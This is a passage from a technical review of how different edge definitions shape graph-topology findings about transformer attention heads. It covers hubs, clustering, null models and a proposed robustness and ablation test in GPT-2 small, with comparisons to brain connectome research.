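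The random model also has much lower modularity than the trained one (0.008 compared with 0.176), so the communities depend on training. Neither value can be compared with the 0.283 for Wang's composition graph of the same model, because Wang kept only 7.5% of permitted pairs and Li and colleagues kept every positive correlation. Comparing which heads each community contains would be more informative. In Wang's partition, all five induction heads share a community with two of the three main name-copying heads, whereas the activity-based communities partly separate the circuit's roles. No one seems to have compared the two partitions directly, although both cover the same 144 heads.

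Agreement between weight-based and activity-based graphs can also come from a model's design. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of heads share key and value weights, so heads in the same group have nearly identical incoming K and V edges in the weight-based graph. Their incoming Q edges are also slightly more similar than those of heads in different groups (average cosine similarity of 0.981 versus 0.958). In the activity-based graph, an average of 79.5% of each group's heads fell into the same community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling heads within layers. Both graphs therefore reflect this grouping, which would raise their measured agreement even if they had no learned structure in common.

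In Bleher's networks, clustering can depend heavily on which edges a method permits. The circuit methods cover only connections between two neighbouring layers, so their graphs have no triangles and a clustering coefficient of zero. The simplicial complex for each quadrant in the eight-neuron network has ten edges and contains triangles, because edges within a layer can close them. The size of a complex is not evidence of learning here either, since five of the twelve complexes from untrained networks were larger than the complex for the same quadrant in the trained network with the same layer sizes.

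### Hub identity

Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for hubs by finding which later head receives the highest kernel score from each earlier head, and which earlier head sends the highest score to each later one. The leading sender in the same model depends on the channel. It is head 7.6 for queries, 4.7 for keys and 0.1 for values. Head 4.7 is also the leading receiver in the value channel.

These rankings do not correct for layer position, which gives late heads many more possible senders than early ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues considered dividing the scores by the number of possible senders but decided against it because it inflated the scores of early heads.

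Head 4.7 attends mostly to its own position. It looks like a relay because it reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and many later heads read from the directions it writes to. But the residual stream already carries information forward at each position, so the model may not need this relay. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that separating the head's contribution from the residual stream's would take further analysis.

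The paper's main text does not list the hubs for the composition score, so readers cannot count how many heads are hubs under both measures. Previous-token head 4.11 is prominent under both. It has high kernel scores with many later heads in the K channel, and it is the leading K writer into every induction head in Wang's composition graph.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested more broadly whether heads with known roles appear near the top of each ranking. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads, adding some previous-token and induction heads to the published circuit. They then ranked head pairs by each score and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top pairs consist mostly of labelled heads. A random ranking would score about 0.25.

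| Score | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Composition score, simplified | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 |
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |

The simplified score helps explain the difference. In the Q channel, it uses only the writer's output weights and the reader's query weights, leaving out the writer's value weights and the reader's key weights. The simplification hardly changes the result for queries and keys, so most of the kernel's advantage there must come from ignoring the gains. For values, the simplification accounts for the improvement, and the kernel is slightly worse than the simplified score.

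The kernel also averaged higher than the composition score in two other small models, with 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B. But all these labels come from one task. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may highlight heads that matter for something else, so its low results here don't prove that its hubs are wrong.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked attention heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. A head's average edge weight is its strength divided by a constant, so these rankings match the rankings by strength in the synergy and redundancy graphs. Heads in the middle layers ranked higher for synergy, while heads in early and late layers ranked higher for redundancy. The same recordings can therefore yield hubs in different parts of the model, depending on the edge definition.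 The pattern appeared in several model families and developed during the training of Pythia-1B, so it is not a fixed result of layer order.

Both studies then disabled heads in order of this difference. Disabling heads that ranked higher for synergy changed the output more than disabling random heads, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also lowered accuracy on mathematics questions faster. But neither study matched the random heads for depth. If middle layers matter more for these tasks, any ranking that favours them would have a larger effect than random selection, even if synergy doesn't identify the most important heads within a layer.

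Contribution-based and patched edges can differ for components such as UNPACK's layer 0 hubs, which contribute about equally whether or not a name repeats. Chen and colleagues measured how often each component appeared among those feeding the three known connections, on prompts with and without the task. Components in layers 2 to 6 that path patching had identified appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often without the task. The strongest other components appeared at most 19 points less often, and in layer 0 both groups barely changed. A graph based on total contribution would therefore keep the layer 0 hubs, while one based on the difference between the two sets of prompts would lose most of them.

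### Pairs of definitions without a comparison

The table lists the ten possible pairings of the five main edge definitions. Attribution here means EAP and its variants.

| Pair | What researchers have compared |
|---|---|
| Composition and activity | Edge weights over all head pairs |
| Composition and patching | Whether heads or pairs from a known circuit score highly |
| Patching and attribution | Sizes of edge effects and recovery of known circuits |
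| Activity and patching | Whether communities match the roles in a known circuit |
| Rollout and patching | Importance of input tokens, not edges |
| Rollout and attribution | Importance of input tokens by gradient, not edges |
| Composition and rollout | No known comparison |
| Composition and attribution | No known comparison |
| Activity and rollout | No known comparison |
| Activity and attribution | No known comparison |

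There seems to be no published comparison of degree distribution, clustering or hub rankings in the same transformer for any of these pairs. Researchers have measured how well patching and attribution agree edge by edge, but no one appears to have checked whether the remaining errors are concentrated on a few nodes. EAP tends to overestimate the effects of edges leaving the embedding, which could make the embedding look like more of a hub than it is.

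Composition and attribution would be the easiest of the missing pairs to compare. Both methods can use attention heads as nodes and draw edges from earlier to later layers, and Wang's map and the EAP code both cover GPT-2 small. Pairs involving rollout are harder to compare because rollout's nodes are tokens, so researchers would first have to agree on how to map tokens to heads.

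## Testing whether a topological conclusion survives a change of edge

Neuroscientists have built graphs of the same brains in several ways to measure how much their conclusions about topology depend on the method. Broad conclusions, such as that the network is a small world, often held, but the locations of hubs were much less stable. These studies also show what a similar test for transformers needs to control.

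### The same brains, analysed differently

Hosseini and Kesler used their three nulls to compare 31 healthy young people with 28 young survivors of leukaemia. Both groups had a small-world index above 1 under every null, but the evidence for a group difference depended on the null. Clustering relative to the null was always higher in the healthy group. The p-value for this difference was 0.046 with the degree-preserving null, 0.151 with the null that matched the distribution of correlations, and 0.371 with the null that shuffled the original data. The path-length difference changed sign between low and high densities, but it was never close to significant.

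*Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010) shows that graph measures also depend on the number of nodes and the density. The same set of brain scans gave a small-world index of 7.84 when the cortex was divided into 998 regions and 1.84 when it was divided into 66. Both networks counted as small-world, but the size of the index depended heavily on how the cortex was divided. In simulated networks, fixing the density made normalized clustering and path length much less sensitive to the number of nodes. Huang and colleagues kept the density fixed, which should remove much of this problem from their comparison of models with different numbers of heads.

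However, matching density adds weak connections, which may be noise, to a graph with few strong ones, and removes some strong connections from a graph with many. Van Wijk and colleagues found no completely unbiased method.

*The human brain connectome weighted by the myelin content* (Nelson, Royer and colleagues, 2023) is the closest precedent for changing the edge definition itself. They built one wiring diagram of 414 regions from 50 adults and weighted its edges in seven ways, so only the weights differed. The small-world index was above 1 for every weighting, ranging from about 1.6 to 2.5. The rich club was clear when the weights measured the number or total thickness of fibres, but absent when they measured myelin (the insulation around fibres) or fractional anisotropy (how strongly water diffuses in one direction). The hubs had the same connections in every version, but when weighted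 by myelin or fractional anisotropy, the connections between them were weaker than chance predicts.

Gajwani, Oldham and colleagues (2023) tested hubs more thoroughly in *Can hubs of the human connectome be identified consistently with diffusion MRI?*, processing scans of 294 people in 1,760 ways. The distribution of node strength was skewed towards high values every time, so the conclusion that some regions have more connections than others always held. But only 25% of the versions were more skewed than an exponential distribution, their benchmark for a heavy tail, so the stronger conclusion that a few regions dominate usually did not hold.

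Hub locations varied even more. With a 200-region atlas, rank correlations between the node strengths from different processing methods ranged from −0.11 to 1.00, with an average of 0.47. Density had little effect on strength, but the fibre-tracing algorithm had a large effect. Strength also correlated with each region's surface area, with a median correlation of 0.82. Two methods can therefore agree on the hubs because both assign higher strength to larger regions. In a transformer, layer position and weight norms could produce similar agreement.

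### A test for transformers

No one appears to have published a full test of this kind for transformers. A workable version, combining these precedents with existing methods, would have five steps:

1. Choose one model and one set of nodes. GPT-2 small's 144 heads suit most of the definitions, and the 9,504 permitted head pairs are then the possible edges for all of them.
2. Compute every edge definition on those pairs. Use the same rules throughout for signs, MLPs, and the query, key and value channels.
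3. Keep the same number of edges from each definition, at several densities. Densities of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% correspond to about 190, 475, 950 and 1,901 edges.
4. Build null graphs separately for each definition, and compare each statistic with its own null.
5. Repeat the measurements with new prompts and different corruptions to find out how much each definition disagrees with itself.

Some edge definitions need adjusting for this test. Same-layer edges must be removed from a similarity graph. Standard rollout gives every permitted head pair the same weight, so the test can only use a version of rollout that follows the weight from a chosen token to a chosen position. For ACDC, the threshold has to be varied to produce a graph at each density.

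Equal edge counts matter for measuring overlap as well as clustering. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared variants of EAP in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On one task, a variant's overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so they shared 3 of 35 distinct edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36.

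The fourth step requires two kinds of null. Swapping edges while preserving degree and layer order can show whether clustering is unusual for those degrees. It cannot test the degree distribution, because every randomized graph has the same one. For that, one has to randomize the scores before choosing edges:

| Edge definition | What to randomize | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Composition score | The orientation of each head's writing directions | The gain of each direction |
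| Similarity of activity | The timing of each head's activity | The head's own pattern of slow and fast variation |
| EAP | The direction of each sender's change | The sizes of the changes and gradients |
| Path patching | Which head pair gets each measured effect, within each pair of layers | The effects measured between those two layers |

Wang's rotation null is a version of the first row, and Li and colleagues use the second. Randomizing the timing also removes any correlation caused by sharing the residual stream. A graph that exceeds this null therefore has related activity, which may come entirely from shared input. The last two rows are untested suggestions.

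Li and colleagues also permute the heads within each layer before recomputing the composition weights. If each head's matrices move together, the result is the original graph with different labels, so its clustering and degree distribution can't change. The permutation is therefore useless as a null model for those two statistics, but it is well suited to testing hub overlap, which depends on the labels.

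### Noise within one definition

Graphs built with two different edge definitions can't be expected to match more closely than graphs built with the same definition on different prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured patching effects in GPT-2 small for individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and for EAP scores it often exceeded the mean.

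This variation carries over to the selected edges. Redrawing the prompts at random with replacement produced EAP-IG circuits with an average overlap of 0.561. Paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.799, but this average leaves out one of the three tasks, so it doesn't establish that wording matters less than sampling. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that the prompt templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, which is a reason to doubt that wording matters less. It is therefore safer to measure sampling noise within each template first and then compare templates.

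Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples, and an average overlap of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. A topology study should also compute its own statistics on each resample, since clustering may be stable when the edges are not. It should vary the corruption as well, because Méloux and colleagues found that when they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the circuit changed with the amount of noise.

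For composition scores, which have no sampling noise, the equivalent check is to vary the preprocessing.

### What it means for a conclusion to survive

Different definitions use different units, so one can't require them to give equal values. A reasonable criterion compares each statistic with its own null:

| Statistic | Quantity to compare | The conclusion survives if |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the degree distribution | Share of all edge ends held by the top tenth of heads | It exceeds the score-based null under every definition |
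| Clustering | Difference from the edge-swap null | It has the same sign and lies outside the null's range under every definition |
| Hub identity | Number of shared hubs | It exceeds a layer-matched baseline and comes close to the overlap between repeats |

Each result should hold over most of the density range, and the degree comparison should treat incoming and outgoing edges separately. How strict to be is a matter of judgement. Five definitions and four densities give 20 comparisons for each statistic, so a few could fall outside the null's range by chance.

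A conclusion about one statistic can survive a change of edge definition while a conclusion about another fails. Swapping the labels of heads within each layer of a head graph keeps the degree distribution and clustering the same, but the hubs can all be different heads. The degrees can also match when the clustering does not. Every node has two edges in both a pair of separate triangles and a ring of six nodes, but the clustering coefficient is 1 for the triangles and 0 for the ring.

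"GPT-2 small has hubs" is a weaker claim than "head 4.11 is a hub", and each needs its own evidence. The weaker claim could hold under every edge definition even if no head were a hub under more than one of them.

### Hub overlap in GPT-2 small

Let each definition's hubs be its top 14 heads, or about a tenth of the 144. If two sets of 14 were random, they would share on average

$$\frac{14 \times 14}{144} \approx 1.36$$

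heads. The chance of sharing four or more would be about 3%, and the chance of sharing five or more about 0.5%. Five shared hubs would therefore look like strong evidence of agreement.

This baseline assumes that every head is equally likely to be a hub. If both definitions favour the same layers, they choose from a smaller pool and share more hubs by chance. Let $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the numbers of hubs that the two definitions place in layer $\ell$. If the choice of heads within each layer were random, the expected overlap would be

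$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{11} \frac{a_\ell\, b_\ell}{12}.$$

Suppose both definitions find all their hubs in the first four layers:

| Layer | Hubs, first definition | Hubs, second definition | Expected shared hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 4.83 |

The baseline has risen from 1.36 to 4.83 shared hubs. If the definitions share seven hubs, the overlap is 5.3 standard deviations above the first baseline but only 1.5 above the second. In that case, the raw overlap of 50% is weak evidence that the definitions agree on particular heads.

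Layer order alone produces similar counts when heads are ranked by out-degree. At 10% density, a graph with randomly chosen permitted edges would have about 5.6 of its 14 hubs in layer 0, 3.9 in layer 1, 2.5 in layer 2 and 2 in later layers. Two independent graphs of this kind would share about 4.6 hubs on average. In the full graph, the top 14 heads by out-degree are all 12 heads in layer 0 and two in layer 1. Two definitions with those layer counts would share an average of 12.3 hubs by chance.

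Ranking by total degree avoids the part of this bias that comes from layer order, because every head in GPT-2 small has 132 permitted partners. A learned preference for certain layers could still raise the baseline. Permuting the hub labels within each layer many times and counting the overlap each time gives the distribution of chance values as well as their average.

Matching layers removes any agreement about which layers contain hubs, and that agreement may be a real finding. If two definitions both place their hubs in the middle layers, where layer order gives no advantage in out-degree, they agree about something the model learned. This is best reported separately from agreement about heads within a layer. Layer position can also reduce the overlap between hub sets. If one definition places its hubs in layers 0 to 3 and another in layers 8 to 11, they share no hubs, even if they rank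 the heads within each layer the same way.

Other shared biases need similar treatment. Gajwani and colleagues removed the linear effect of surface area from node strength, and the remaining strengths still had an average correlation of 0.63 with the originals. In a transformer, one could remove the linear effect of each head's weight norm or average output size, then check which heads remain hubs.

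The observed overlap also needs an upper reference point, which is the overlap between repeated runs of the same definition. Suppose two definitions share eight of their 14 hubs. If repeated runs of each definition share only nine, the two definitions agree almost as well as is possible given the noise between runs. If repeated runs share 13, most of the six-hub disagreement reflects a real difference between the definitions.

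### Should different definitions agree?

One objection to this test is that the edge definitions measure different things. For example, a strong composition edge that has no effect when patched may be a channel that the model doesn't use for the task. On this view, disagreement between definitions is information about the model, and requiring them all to agree would discard true findings.

In brain research, Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025) computed 239 measures of the relationship between regional activities in the same 326 people (*Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*). Most measures had some hubs in common, but those that remove the influence of other regions also produced prominent hubs in areas that were less prominent under the rest. Physical wiring explained between 0% and 25% of the variance in the edges, depending on the measure. The researchers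 note that functional connectivity has no straightforward ground truth and recommend choosing a measure to suit the research question.

The objection is right about individual findings. The finding that a head is a hub in a patching graph for the Mary-and-John task remains true even if composition scores rank that head low. But anyone who accepts the objection also accepts that a model has several topologies, so they can't call one result "the model's topology". They have to state the edge definition, and usually the task, corruption and density as well. They can omit the edge definition only if the conclusion holds across definitions, and even then they should list the ones tested.

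The objection does not account for every disagreement. EAP is designed to estimate the effects of patching, so if the two methods give different hubs on the same prompts, at least part of the difference is estimation error. The same is true of most disagreements between variants of EAP.

Reproducing a result under one edge definition doesn't show that it holds under another. *Meta-connectomic analysis maps consistent, reproducible, and transcriptionally relevant functional connectome hubs* applied a single protocol to 5,212 healthy adults in 61 cohorts and found highly consistent hubs, whereas earlier studies with different methods had largely disagreed. A standard protocol for transformers could likewise make hubs reproducible, even if a different kind of edge would give different hubs.

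### Ablating shared and unshared hubs

Ablation can test whether hubs shared by two edge definitions matter more to performance than hubs found under only one. If each definition gives 14 hubs and seven are shared, there are three groups of seven: the shared hubs, those unique to the first definition, and those unique to the second. The test replaces each group's outputs with constant averages, as Wang did for a community of heads, and measures how much performance drops. Each group needs its own random controls, drawn from heads that are not hubs under either definition, with the same number of heads in each layer.

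If ablating the shared hubs does more damage, relative to the controls, than ablating either group of hubs found by only one definition, agreement between definitions is a useful sign of importance. If ablating the hubs found by only one definition does as much damage as ablating the shared ones, that definition detects important heads that the other misses. If ablating them does no more damage than ablating the controls, they may be artefacts, or they may matter for something the test didn't measure. The test should therefore include several tasks and ordinary text.

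The choice of task can make this test circular. Path patching selects heads by their effect on the answers to particular prompts, so its hubs will tend to look important on those prompts. Using new prompts for the same task only partly reduces this problem. Testing on tasks that weren't used to build either graph gives a fairer comparison.

The number of control sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. Wang used five random sets, so even if the tested group does more damage than each of them, the smallest possible p-value from ranking is 1/6. A hundred sets would allow a p-value of about 0.01, but layers with many hubs may not have enough other heads to form that many sets. If eight of the 12 heads in layer 0 are hubs under one definition or the other, only four remain as controls there.

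One should ablate each group as a whole as well as head by head, because backup heads can hide the effect of removing a single head. Even a clear result would be about the heads, not the pattern of edges between them. To test a claimed rich club, one could corrupt only the edges among its members and compare the damage with that from corrupting the same number of other edges between the same layers.
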